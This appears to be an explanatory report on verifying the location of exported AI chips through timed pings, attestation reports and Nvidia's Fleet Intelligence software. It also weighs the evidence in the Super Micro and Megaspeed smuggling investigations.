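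A deliberate delay can also be innocent. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a chip that holds back its reply until the measurement only just confirms that it is in the permitted region, which would keep the data centre's more exact position private. A reply that arrives within the time limit still gives the oversight body the confirmation it needs, so it has no reason to object.

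Added delay does more harm when the system estimates a device's most likely location than when it calculates how far away the device could be. IAPS cites an older study in which attackers used delays to move a device's estimated position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. When the system calculates a maximum distance, extra delay can only widen the circle of possible locations, so the true location stays inside it.

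Removing delay is harder than adding it, but operators can remove some. They cannot make a signal travel faster than light does in fibre, but they can use a dedicated cable to avoid the queues and detours on ordinary lines. A server that has calibrated its formula to ordinary traffic could then underestimate the distance to the chip. In the Tokyo test, a 9.33 ms round trip corresponded to about 400 km, or 43 km per millisecond. A server that used this ratio everywhere would place a chip with a 9.33 ms reply within 400 km, but with a dedicated cable the chip could be up to 933 km away.

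The later *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes calibration using a curve that about 95% of observed timings fall under. IAPS estimates that renting a strand of dark fibre, cable that ordinary internet traffic does not use, costs $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. Over a short distance, anyone smuggling millions of dollars' worth of chips could afford that.

Radio and laser links can carry signals faster than fibre. To allow for them, the server would have to assume the vacuum speed of light, which raises the maximum distance from 100 to 150 km per millisecond of reply time. The Singapore results would still hold. A 3 ms reply to Singapore would put the chip within 450 km of the server, and a 5 ms reply to Hong Kong would put it within 750 km. The check is harder near a border. The LessWrong post puts Seoul 38 km from North Korea, so even at fibre speed a server there would have to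 require a reply within 0.38 ms, and signing alone might take longer.

### When no reply comes

If a chip does not reply, there is no reply time to put into the formula, so the chip could be anywhere. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) points out that a chip cannot reply while it is in transit or in a warehouse, when a smuggler could most easily divert it. A reply will also be missing if the chip has failed or has no power, or if the trusted servers are down. Firewalls normally block pings from outside, so the operator has to let them through, and a new customer could plausibly forget to do this.

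If 300 of an operator's 10,000 chips stop answering pings, the operator might say that they have all died. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, about 45 of the 10,000 chips would fail each year, and it would take almost seven years for 300 to fail. The rate is rough because it is based on only about five replacements a year, and another centre could have a worse record. A faulty firmware update could easily stop 300 chips from replying at once, but they would still be in the building.

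The oversight body can ask to see some of the silent chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the operator 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The operator can do this even if the chips are broken. If 30 of the 300 silent chips had gone to China, a random request for 20 would have about an 89% chance of including at least one of those 30.

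A smuggler might still get a chip back in time, since a flight from southern China to Singapore takes about four hours. The proposal suggests requiring an established courier, whose collection records would make this harder. The smuggler might also send a different chip with a false serial number. A dead chip can't prove its identity by signing a challenge, as a working one can, so embassy staff would have to examine the hardware. If they had doubts, or if the chips arrived late, someone would have to visit the building.

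For chips that are legitimately offline, the later *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes requiring operators to report events such as resale and decommissioning. These reports are still company declarations. They are useful mainly because they commit the operator to an account before anyone asks, which an inspector can then check against the chips on the shelves.

### Dependence on the signing key

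The server measures its distance from the key, not from the chip. If an operator could copy the key out of a chip, a small computer in Singapore could answer every challenge in 3 ms while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, argue that a well-equipped attacker with physical access to the chip might be able to copy the key, though the risk depends on the chip's security hardware.

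Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences. Their program makes parts of a chip compete to update a counter, and the order in which they finish differs from chip to chip. In tests on 24 Nvidia H200s, it matched a chip to its earlier record 98.8% of the time, and 100% of the time when it could use the better of two runs. These results are good for 24 chips, but Tee and Happel say the method needs tests on many more, and at different ages and temperatures. If a 1.2% error rate held in a building of 10,000 chips, a single round of checks would misidentify about 120 legitimate chips.

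The fingerprint also takes about 2.9 seconds to compute, which is a serious problem for a location check. A 1% variation in that time is 29 ms, which corresponds to 2,900 km, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. An attacker who made the program run 1% faster could hide a move between those cities. For now, fingerprints look more useful for confirming which chip is answering, while a separate, much quicker exchange limits how far away the chip could be. The two exchanges would need a secure link, since otherwise one machine could answer the first and another the second.

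### Measurements on real chips

Earlier tests of internet timing used ordinary computers. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) combined signed pings from several servers in a calculation designed to withstand some dishonest participants. The later *Location Verification for AI Chips* reports that this method was accurate to about 100 km in the United States with 450 servers.

Alpay and Alpay ran their tests on rented AI chips in 2026. For an Nvidia B200, 169 volunteer-run measuring devices around the world timed the connection. Alpay and Alpay discarded one physically impossible reading, evidently caused by a device whose owner had registered the wrong location. Readings from the other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations tried. For an older V100, which had fewer measuring devices nearby, the readings placed the machine within 270 km of its claimed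 location and also ruled out all 11 false ones.

The number and position of the servers made a large difference. In another test, on a machine in Sofia, Alpay and Alpay got timings from only 30 reference points, and the tightest limit was 3,168 km. That ruled out Singapore and New York but not Reykjavik, so they needed other network records to settle the matter.

The experiment used the right sort of chips in real data centres, and 44 km is easily accurate enough to tell Singapore from China. But the operators had no reason to cheat and did not try. The devices also timed a network port on the host machine rather than a signed reply from the chip, whose identity came from a separate fingerprint test. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the timing can be accurate, but it does little to show that the whole protocol can withstand a smuggler. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI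 Chip Exports* mentions a rudimentary prototype on Nvidia's H100 chips that comes closer to the full design. Nvidia has since built optional software that estimates a chip's country from delays to Nvidia's servers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*.

### Pings compared with inspections

In October 2026, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a comparison of methods for locating a chip. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, explained the findings to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The researchers sorted the methods into five groups: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, network mapping and pings. Only physical inspections and pings met all four of their criteria, which required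 a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

All the other methods fell short on security. For example, IAPS reports that researchers built a device to fake GPS signals for about $200, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that an operator could replace a live video inspection with a deepfake. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend that BIS at first accept any method that meets all four criteria. This is stricter than the June draft of the Chip Security Act, which would let Commerce accept some company declarations. The recommendation also suggests that BIS should treat a mailed-in chip as slight reassurance rather than proof.

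The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips pings and physical inspections would be expected to find for their cost. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. The result is plausible, because checking another chip costs little once a server network exists, while every inspection requires someone to travel. But all 10 million runs can share a mistaken assumption. Any such model requires a figure for how many chips smugglers divert, and Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody knows whether the undetected share is nearer 50% or 90%. He also said that the amount of smuggling the checks would deter is "unknowable".

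Feldgoise also said that pings have serious limitations, and CSET concludes that the best system would probably add a small number of physical inspections. Pings can clear most compliant chips cheaply, so inspectors can spend their time on chips that reply slowly or not at all. But even a ping system that found many diverted chips per dollar would leave inspectors with a very long list if compliant chips often failed too.

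Estimates of the cost of pings vary. In 2024, IAPS estimated that a few dozen servers would cover the world and that the whole scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* estimates up to $1 million for firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers. A denser network would explain some of the difference, since AI Frontiers mentions figures of up to 500 servers for good accuracy worldwide. Even $2.5 million a year is more than the roughly $2 million a year that the Congressional Budget Office expected the Chip Security Act to need. But chip companies could run the servers themselves, and the sums are tiny compared with their profits.

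### Who is using the chip

Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist, objects in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) that location is the wrong thing to measure. Hoefer gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company, or might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A ping would give the same result in both cases. Hoefer also says that operators could easily route pings through proxies. This objection is weaker, because a proxy without the chip's key can only make the reply slower.

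Supporters largely accept the first point. The later *Location Verification for AI Chips* puts remote use of chips in permitted countries outside its scope and says that such use needs separate enforcement. Commerce has begun to look more closely at who runs a data centre. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that a November rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in arms-embargoed countries and requires licences for five more countries.

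A cloud provider in Singapore could answer every ping within 3 ms while renting all its chips to a developer in Shenzhen. To find the remote user, an auditor would need the provider's customer checks, billing records and logs of which customer had which chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes audits that estimate the total computing a customer did by multiplying the number of chips rented by their speed, their hours of use and how busy they were. However, the provider keeps most of those records itself, and a customer can conceal their identity by renting through a front company.

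## Attestation reports and Nvidia's optional monitoring software

A ping is only as trustworthy as the key and firmware that produce it. An oversight body can check the firmware through attestation, in which a device signs a cryptographic report on its identity, firmware and settings. Cloud customers already request these reports before sending confidential data to a rented machine. Companies that run attestation systems regularly find machines that are genuine but missing recent updates, so they have developed intermediate grades between trusted and untrusted.

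### How a device proves its state

The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate that vouches for it. The check then has four steps.

1. When the machine starts, it computes a short number, called a hash, from each piece of firmware before running it. Altering even one character of the firmware produces a different hash. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
2. A verifier (the manufacturer, a customer or a regulator) sends the chip a new random number, as in a ping.
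3. The chip combines the number with the measurements and signs the result.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes of firmware the manufacturer has approved.

Nvidia follows much the same procedure. It produces reference values whenever it builds a new version of a chip's start-up firmware. Its Remote Attestation Service compares these values with the chip's signed measurements and returns a pass or fail result.

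A valid attestation report shows that a genuine chip was running approved firmware when it signed the report, but not where the chip was, who was using it or for what. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen with its firmware unaltered would still pass. To establish location, the oversight body also needs to measure how long the chip takes to reply.

### Grades between pass and fail

Intel runs a similar scheme for protected areas of memory in its server processors, which many data centres use alongside AI chips. Several of the status values Intel publishes for the scheme indicate less than full approval.

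| Intel status | What it shows | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Up to date | Firmware and settings match the current reference values | None needed |
| Software hardening needed | The firmware is current, but programs must add their own protection against a known flaw | The developer has not rebuilt the program yet |
| Configuration needed | The firmware is current, but a setting may leave the machine exposed | The operator left a performance feature switched on |
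| Out of date | The machine lacks a security fix | The operator is still testing the fix, or waiting for it |
| Revoked | Intel no longer considers the machine trustworthy in its present state | A serious flaw affects every machine of that kind |

Each verifier decides whether to accept a machine that gets one of the three middle grades. A verifier might let an out-of-date server do routine work but refuse to send it medical records.

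### One flaw from disclosure to repair

In August 2022 security researcher Daniel Moghimi privately told Intel about a flaw, later named Downfall, that let one program read another's data. Even data in the protected areas was at risk. For the next year, an affected machine could still count as up to date because Intel had not yet published a fix.

Intel released the fix in August 2023, when Moghimi made the flaw public. After such a fix, Intel commonly publishes two sets of new reference values, an early set on the day of disclosure and a standard set about six weeks later, and verifiers choose which to use. On that timetable, an unpatched server would count as out of date from August for a verifier using the early set and from the second half of September for one using the standard set.

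Each verifier then chooses its own grace period. A bank might reject the server the same day, while a university might accept it until the end of term. An oversight body would also have to choose a period, and it would be better to announce it in advance than to argue about it with an operator who is already late.

An out-of-date status is good evidence that the server lacks the fix, but it doesn't show why. Operators often receive these fixes through the server's manufacturer, and some manufacturers are slower than others. Intel estimated that the Downfall fix could slow some workloads by up to 50%, so an operator might reasonably want to test it first. An operator planning to cheat might also prefer an unpatched server, since a flaw that exposes protected data may help someone steal the signing key.

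The oversight body can find out when the manufacturer released the fix for that model and how quickly other operators installed it. Suppose almost all of them installed it within 60 days, and one operator still hasn't after 200. That operator can no longer blame the manufacturer for the delay. The fix may slow the processor too much for a job the operator runs, but then the operator should have test results to show this.

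An operator who patches late can regain trust because Intel ties its signing keys to the firmware version. A thief who copied a key from an unpatched server could not use it to sign a report showing the updated firmware.

### Nvidia's six results

Nvidia's documentation page *Get inventory report* lists six possible results for a machine's integrity check: verified, unverified, degraded, pending, unsupported and unknown. The page does not define them, but each machine's record has more detailed fields that can help explain a poor result.

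One field in the record shows whether Nvidia's service fetched the reference values. If it didn't, the likely cause is a network or server fault, and the operator may have done nothing wrong. Another field lists measurements that didn't match those values. A mismatch with a valid signature means the chip was running something other than the expected firmware, which the operator has to explain. The record also shows whether Nvidia has revoked the chip's certificate.

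An inspector should read these fields as well as the headline result, because the two can disagree in real records. They disagree in the sample record on Nvidia's page, which is evidently filler but has a "verified" headline and a failed attestation.

The "unsupported" result corresponds to an operator's claim that a chip never had the control. Nvidia offers these checks through its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software, which can attest only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The software can monitor chips from the older Hopper generation, including the H100, but cannot attest them. An operator with H100s can therefore truthfully say that it can offer only weaker evidence through this software, and an inspector can confirm that from the model number. The same claim about a Blackwell chip would be wrong, although a fault could still prevent the check from working.

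### Physical access

In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers defeated attestation on some of them. A valid report is therefore weaker evidence when an adversary has physical access to the machine that produced it.

Cloud customers have less reason to worry about physical tampering, because the data centre's locks and guards usually protect them. But under an export rule, the operator suspected of a violation may own the data centre and have plenty of time to take a server apart. An operator who extracted a chip's key could forge both its attestation reports and its ping replies.

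*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that such hardware must resist well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. Ansari proposes a more attainable standard: a determined attacker might get into the hardware but would leave traces. Nuclear inspectors use seals in roughly this way. Somebody has to look for the traces, so a regulator that relied on signed reports would still have to examine a sample of the machines. Purpose-built hardware could resist tampering better, but operators don't have it yet.

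### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an optional service to help data centres keep their chips running. It was free and generally available by May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends Nvidia data on power, temperature, memory use, errors and how busy the chips are. Nvidia's *Get detailed node information* shows that each machine's record also includes chip serial numbers, firmware versions and internet addresses. An auditor could use the serial numbers to match the chips in these records with those on an export licence. The agent cannot change the chips' settings, and Nvidia (2026) has published the agent's code so outsiders can check what it collects.

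The software also estimates a chip's location from reply delays. An Nvidia official told Reuters that the estimate would be about as precise as those from other internet services, according to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). The estimate could show which country a chip is in, but probably not which building.

Some of the location information is much weaker evidence than a timing measurement. Operators assign their machines to "compute zones", which usually represent a data centre or region, and users can edit a zone's GPS coordinates, according to Nvidia's *Grouping and Tagging* page. An operator could give a zone in Shenzhen the coordinates of Singapore. The coordinates are therefore the operator's own declaration, even when they appear on a map beside measured data. Each machine's record also has fields for city, country,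 latitude and longitude, but none for how Nvidia obtained these values or how inaccurate they might be, so an auditor would need to ask about both.

Nvidia can sign an inventory report, which lets an auditor detect changes the operator makes after downloading it, but the signature cannot correct false information the operator supplied earlier. Because the monitoring agent runs on the operator's server, someone with administrator rights could probably falsify most of its readings. The chip's signed measurements would be much harder to fake.

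Nvidia made stronger claims for the software over the following year. In December 2025 the company confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026). On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that the company had deployed the software to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling", and added that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

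The claim about detection is plausible for chips whose operators have installed the agent, though Huang did not say how many diverted chips it had found. Preventing smuggling is harder. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that Nvidia could not switch off a chip that turned up in China, but could probably use the data to work out how it got there. The software would therefore prevent smuggling mainly by deterring smugglers, who could evade it by not installing the agent on the chips they moved.

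### When silence becomes informative

While installation was optional, a missing agent was almost worthless as evidence, because most honest operators had probably not installed it on most of their chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the software covered more than 100,000 chips by the end of November 2026. Nvidia's own cloud service alone has hundreds of thousands of chips.

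On 30 November Nvidia said it would make the software mandatory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Stanciuc reports that the records feed into BIS audits and that Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. Martin (2026) notes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia's new compliance measures have particular implications for its partners in Malaysia and Singapore.

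An example with invented figures illustrates how much the requirement could change the strength of an operator's silence as evidence of diversion. The example starts with a 5% probability that the operator has diverted chips.

| | Honest operators with unreported chips | Diverting operators with unreported chips | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation optional | 90 in 100 | 99 in 100 | 1.1 | About 5% |
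| Installation required and easy, deadline past | 4 in 100 | 60 in 100 | 15 | About 44% |

The second row assumes that some diverting operators would find a way to fake reports for missing chips. Even so, the absence of reports would be more informative, because few honest operators would still not be sending them.

Whether so few would fail to report depends on how easy the software is to install. In Nvidia's *Inventory* guide, the operator installs a package, creates a password-like token and runs a command, and the machine should then appear on Nvidia's list within about five minutes. This is a small job for one server, but an honest company with 10,000 chips could take weeks to test and schedule it. That work would not explain a year's delay well.

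Even after installation, machines can stop reporting for ordinary reasons. Nvidia's *Usage* guide mentions expired tokens, firewall settings and temporary server faults. It also gives a command for removing a machine from the service when an operator retires it or has trouble logging in. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes describe a software fault, fixed in version 1.4, that stopped a server from sending its initial inventory if the software failed to detect one of its chips. If an operator blamed this fault for 300 missing chips, an inspector could check which version the servers were running and whether the chips appeared after an update.

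The inspector should also ask about machines that are no longer on the active list. Operators can set the service to automatically remove machines that have been offline for a chosen period. Nvidia keeps a record of these removals, and its inventory reports can include the dates when each machine joined and left. If 300 chips left the service a week before the operator applied to renew its export licence, the operator would need to explain why. A gradual loss of 300 chips over several years would look more like ordinary wear.

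The new requirement does not cover every foreign owner. A manufacturer in Malaysia that bought chips for its own research would not be a neocloud, so a lack of reports from it would still be weak evidence of a violation. And because this is Nvidia's rule, an operator that refused to install the software might lose access to Nvidia's products without breaking export law.

### Honest reasons to refuse

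An operator may want to keep its work secret, and records of how busy its chips are could reveal when it was training a large model and how much spare capacity it had. O'Gara and colleagues recognise companies' concerns about trade secrets and warn that governments could use monitoring hardware for surveillance. These concerns are a good reason to limit what the software collects, but a weaker reason to refuse all monitoring, since a location rule does not require a record of how busy each chip is. The agent lets operators disable specific components, so an operator and an inspector might agree on a reduced set of readings.

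Stability is another legitimate concern. Nvidia says the agent should use less than 1% of a server's processor time, but it needs reasonably recent versions of Nvidia's other software. A company six weeks into a training run might have frozen all its software to avoid a crash, and could sensibly refuse to update anything until the run ended. The oversight body could ask for the planned end date and count the chips by hand in the meantime. The company's explanation would be less convincing if it announced another run that couldn't be interrupted just as the first one finished.

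Some data centres are deliberately cut off from the internet, especially those that handle government or military work. The agent cannot send readings to Nvidia from these sites, but it has an offline mode that saves them to files. An operator could edit the files before handing them over, so an inspector would ideally be present when the readings are collected. An operator that refused both to produce files and to admit an inspector would need a reason other than its isolated network.

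Refusals may be hardest to interpret when they come from operators whose governments distrust the supplier. In 2025 China's cybersecurity regulator called Nvidia in for questioning about whether its chips contained backdoors, meaning hidden ways to bypass their security. The Star reports that American calls for location verification prompted the questioning. Nvidia strongly denied having any backdoors. It also objected to building in remote controls, saying they would give hackers a way into the chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025).

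Nvidia cannot use Fleet Intelligence to disable chips, and outside experts can check the agent's published code for hidden functions. But a government could still object to sending records of its country's data centres to an American company. A Chinese firm that had bought its chips legally might refuse the software because its regulator disapproved, and a firm with smuggled chips could give the same reason. An inspector could learn more from the firm's purchase records and the serial numbers on its chips than from its refusal, and checking them does not require a connection to Nvidia.

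## Two smuggling investigations: Super Micro and Megaspeed

American prosecutors allege that smugglers sent Super Micro servers to China and then, in 2025, put serial-number stickers on imitation servers to fool inspectors. A second investigation concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. The two cases have overlapped since 8 December 2026, when prosecutors accused some of the same people of diverting servers for Megaspeed. No court has tried either case, so most of the public evidence is allegations.

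### The charges in the Super Micro case

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* identifies them as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of a server maker; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Each faces one count of conspiring to break export-control law and two lesser conspiracy counts. The charges do not name the company, which is not a defendant, but Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirms that the men were associated with it.

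The servers contained Nvidia chips that require a licence for export to China. Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang directed executives at a Southeast Asian firm, which the charges call "Company-1", to order the servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled them in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, then delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.

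Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The announcement gives no total for how much of that reached China, but it alleges that at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025.

Company-1 told Super Micro that it was the end user, and prosecutors say the defendants helped prepare false records to support this. Super Micro's compliance staff still had doubts, and they put holds on shipments and began audits as the orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

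Prosecutors also allege that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replica servers where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases. Some of these replicas were in a rented warehouse for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. Some of the same replicas were allegedly reused for an end-use check that the Commerce Department planned for December. In an end-use check, officials visit a buyer to confirm that exported goods are where they should be and are being used as declared. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly relabelled the replicas, and surveillance cameras recorded them doing it.

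Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Sun also pleaded not guilty at first but signed a plea agreement in September, as Farrell (2026) reports in *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. The new indictment of 8 December adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company. Sun's agreement probably strengthens the prosecution's case, but it does not prove the guilt of the others, who are presumed innocent.

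Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, has said that the men deceived the company too. This fits the prosecutors' account, in which the replicas were first shown to Super Micro's own compliance team. But if a manager who profits from a sale can influence who audits it, an oversight body should not treat the seller's audit as independent evidence.

### When storage stopped being a good explanation

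The table lists the evidence in the order someone could have seen it, though much of it became public only with the charges. All of it comes from the prosecution's account.

| Date | Evidence | Innocent explanation still available |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 to 2025 | Orders grow so large that compliance staff hold shipments | A new cloud company is expanding quickly |
| During the seller's review | Leases appear to show enough data-centre space | The site exists but is not ready |
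| August 2025 | Auditors visit a warehouse of what look like servers | The servers are in storage |
| Before the December 2025 check | Cameras record men relabelling replicas | None |
| March 2026 | Prosecutors describe messages about delivery addresses in China | None, if the messages are genuine |

Storage was a reasonable explanation at first, since data centres often open late and a buyer may take delivery before the power is connected. It became less convincing as the orders grew. AI chips lose value quickly as better ones come out, so few companies would leave hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers in boxes for long. By August 2025, three months after the largest alleged shipments, an auditor could have checked the explanation without any technology, by asking the landlord whether the lease was real and the electricity supplier when the site would have power.

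Company-1 could not easily have claimed that it had resold the servers lawfully. It had presented itself as the end user, so selling them even to a buyer in a permitted country would have contradicted its own documents. Prosecutors also say that neither the defendants nor Super Micro ever had a licence for China.

The storage explanation fails if someone opens a box and finds a replica. There are honest reasons for a real server to be broken, late or in the wrong building, but it is very hard to think of one for filling a warehouse with replicas labeled as real servers.

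### What Megaspeed bought and what investigators found

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the investigative nonprofit C4ADS, estimates that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. News organisations have described Megaspeed as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. *Nvidia* (Dubitsky, 2026), a commentary very hostile to the chip company, cites Bloomberg's estimate of roughly 136,000 chips, based on customs records. Together, these figures imply a price of about $34,000 per chip, including a share of the server around it.

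The Department of Justice (2026) published a timeline of the investigation in a joint statement with Commerce on 17 November 2026. The table combines that timeline with evidence from other sources.

| Date | Evidence | What an honest company could say |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce notices suspicious activity and opens an investigation | Fast growth looks odd from outside |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales | This is a routine inquiry |
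| June 2025 | Megaspeed resists an inspection and Nvidia stops selling to it | The boxes hold stock for a site that is not ready |
| June 2025 | US agents and Singaporean officials carry out an end-use check | The chips are all accounted for |
| After June 2025 | Megaspeed imports another $787 million of Nvidia chips | Other sellers may lawfully supply us |
| September 2026 | C4ADS describes opaque ownership with possible Chinese ties | Foreign investors and customers are legal |
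| November 2026 | Commerce blacklists Megaspeed and six affiliates | Suspicion is not proof |
| December 2026 | Prosecutors allege diversion on Megaspeed's behalf | The allegations are false |

Huang told senators that Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed because it had resisted inspections of its equipment, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes* that the dispute was about boxes Megaspeed would not open.

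After Megaspeed refused Nvidia's request to open the boxes, storage was no longer the natural explanation, although the refusal did not reveal what was inside. A company might have decent reasons to keep a box sealed. Opening it could let in dust or affect the warranty, and the hardware might already belong to a customer. But Nvidia could presumably have settled any worry about the warranty or sent technicians to handle the equipment. Megaspeed could easily have shown that the servers were in storage, and it put its supply of chips at risk by refusing.

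The end-use check that month should have been more informative, because officials were there in person and interviewed Alice Huang, Megaspeed's chief executive according to the joint statement. The statement does not include the check's findings. According to the statement, the Department of Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation. This suggests that the check did not clear the company, but agents could have found missing chips, inconsistent records or too little to reach a conclusion.

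The later imports are also ambiguous. Bloomberg's finding, reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), amounts to about 23,000 chips at $34,000 each. Nvidia's block applied to its own sales and shipments and did not make it illegal for Megaspeed to buy from other sellers. Commerce did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, until November 2026. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives suspected diversion as the reason. The imports do show that Megaspeed still got Nvidia chips after Nvidia cut it off.

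Evidence of Chinese money is even less useful for locating the chips. Kondi found a web of owners who "may have ties" to China. Dubitsky, citing the *Financial Times*, writes that the Singapore arm of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Culper Research, a short seller that profits if its target's share price falls, had made an earlier allegation about Alibaba. A Chinese lender might want the chips shipped to China, but it might equally want to rent them where they were. Tim Scott complained at the Senate hearing that Chinese developers were renting chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Remote rental could explain both the loan and the size of the purchases even if no chips were shipped to China.

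The December indictment is the first public evidence that bears directly on shipments to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment* (2026) describes diversion "on Behalf of Megaspeed and its Customers". The Associated Press' *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) calls this the administration's most definitive allegation against the company so far. Prosecutors say Shao paid for servers and helped arrange their transport to China. They also say Liaw had a broker buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed. Farrell reports that in an April 2025 text message, Liaw thanked Shao for "bringing big business".

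Until June 2025, Megaspeed could buy Nvidia products under its own name, so using a front company for the Japanese purchase before then would have been hard to explain innocently. After June, a front could have been a way around Nvidia's block, which would be deceptive but would not show that the servers went to China. If each server held eight chips, a common design, 1,000 servers would account for about 8,000 chips, or 6% of the 136,000, so even a conviction over this purchase would not establish where the rest are. Megaspeed has denied the allegations against it.

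### How Huang's account changed

In May 2025 Huang said publicly that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. If the Super Micro charges are accurate, smugglers had just moved half a billion dollars' worth of servers to China in a few weeks. Huang may well have been sincere, since Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and often does not deal with the final user. But a lack of evidence means little unless someone has looked in a way that would have detected diversion. That same month, Commerce asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed.

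By October 2026 Huang was claiming much more. *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026) quotes him as saying of Megaspeed in an interview on 29 October, "We've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one." He said he thought the US government had done so too. Huang did not explain how Nvidia had accounted for the boxes Megaspeed refused to open, or for chips it had bought from others after the block. To check a full count, an outsider would need its date, its method and a list of serial numbers.

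Congress called Huang to testify in December, partly because he had had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, who is no relation. His wording became more careful over three days:

- **1 December, to two House committees:** "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge."
- **3 December, to the Senate Banking Committee:** "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China."

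Hanson (2026) points out in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* that the later sentence describes only what Huang believed, so it would still be true if investigators proved diversion. Huang also said in his written testimony that media reports had raised additional questions about Megaspeed and that he wanted "to get to the bottom of this".

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Huang had admitted under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had reached China. Two days later, Huang told the Senate that "regretfully" he did believe smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang said such leaks probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia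 chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). The charges do not accuse Nvidia or Huang of direct involvement.

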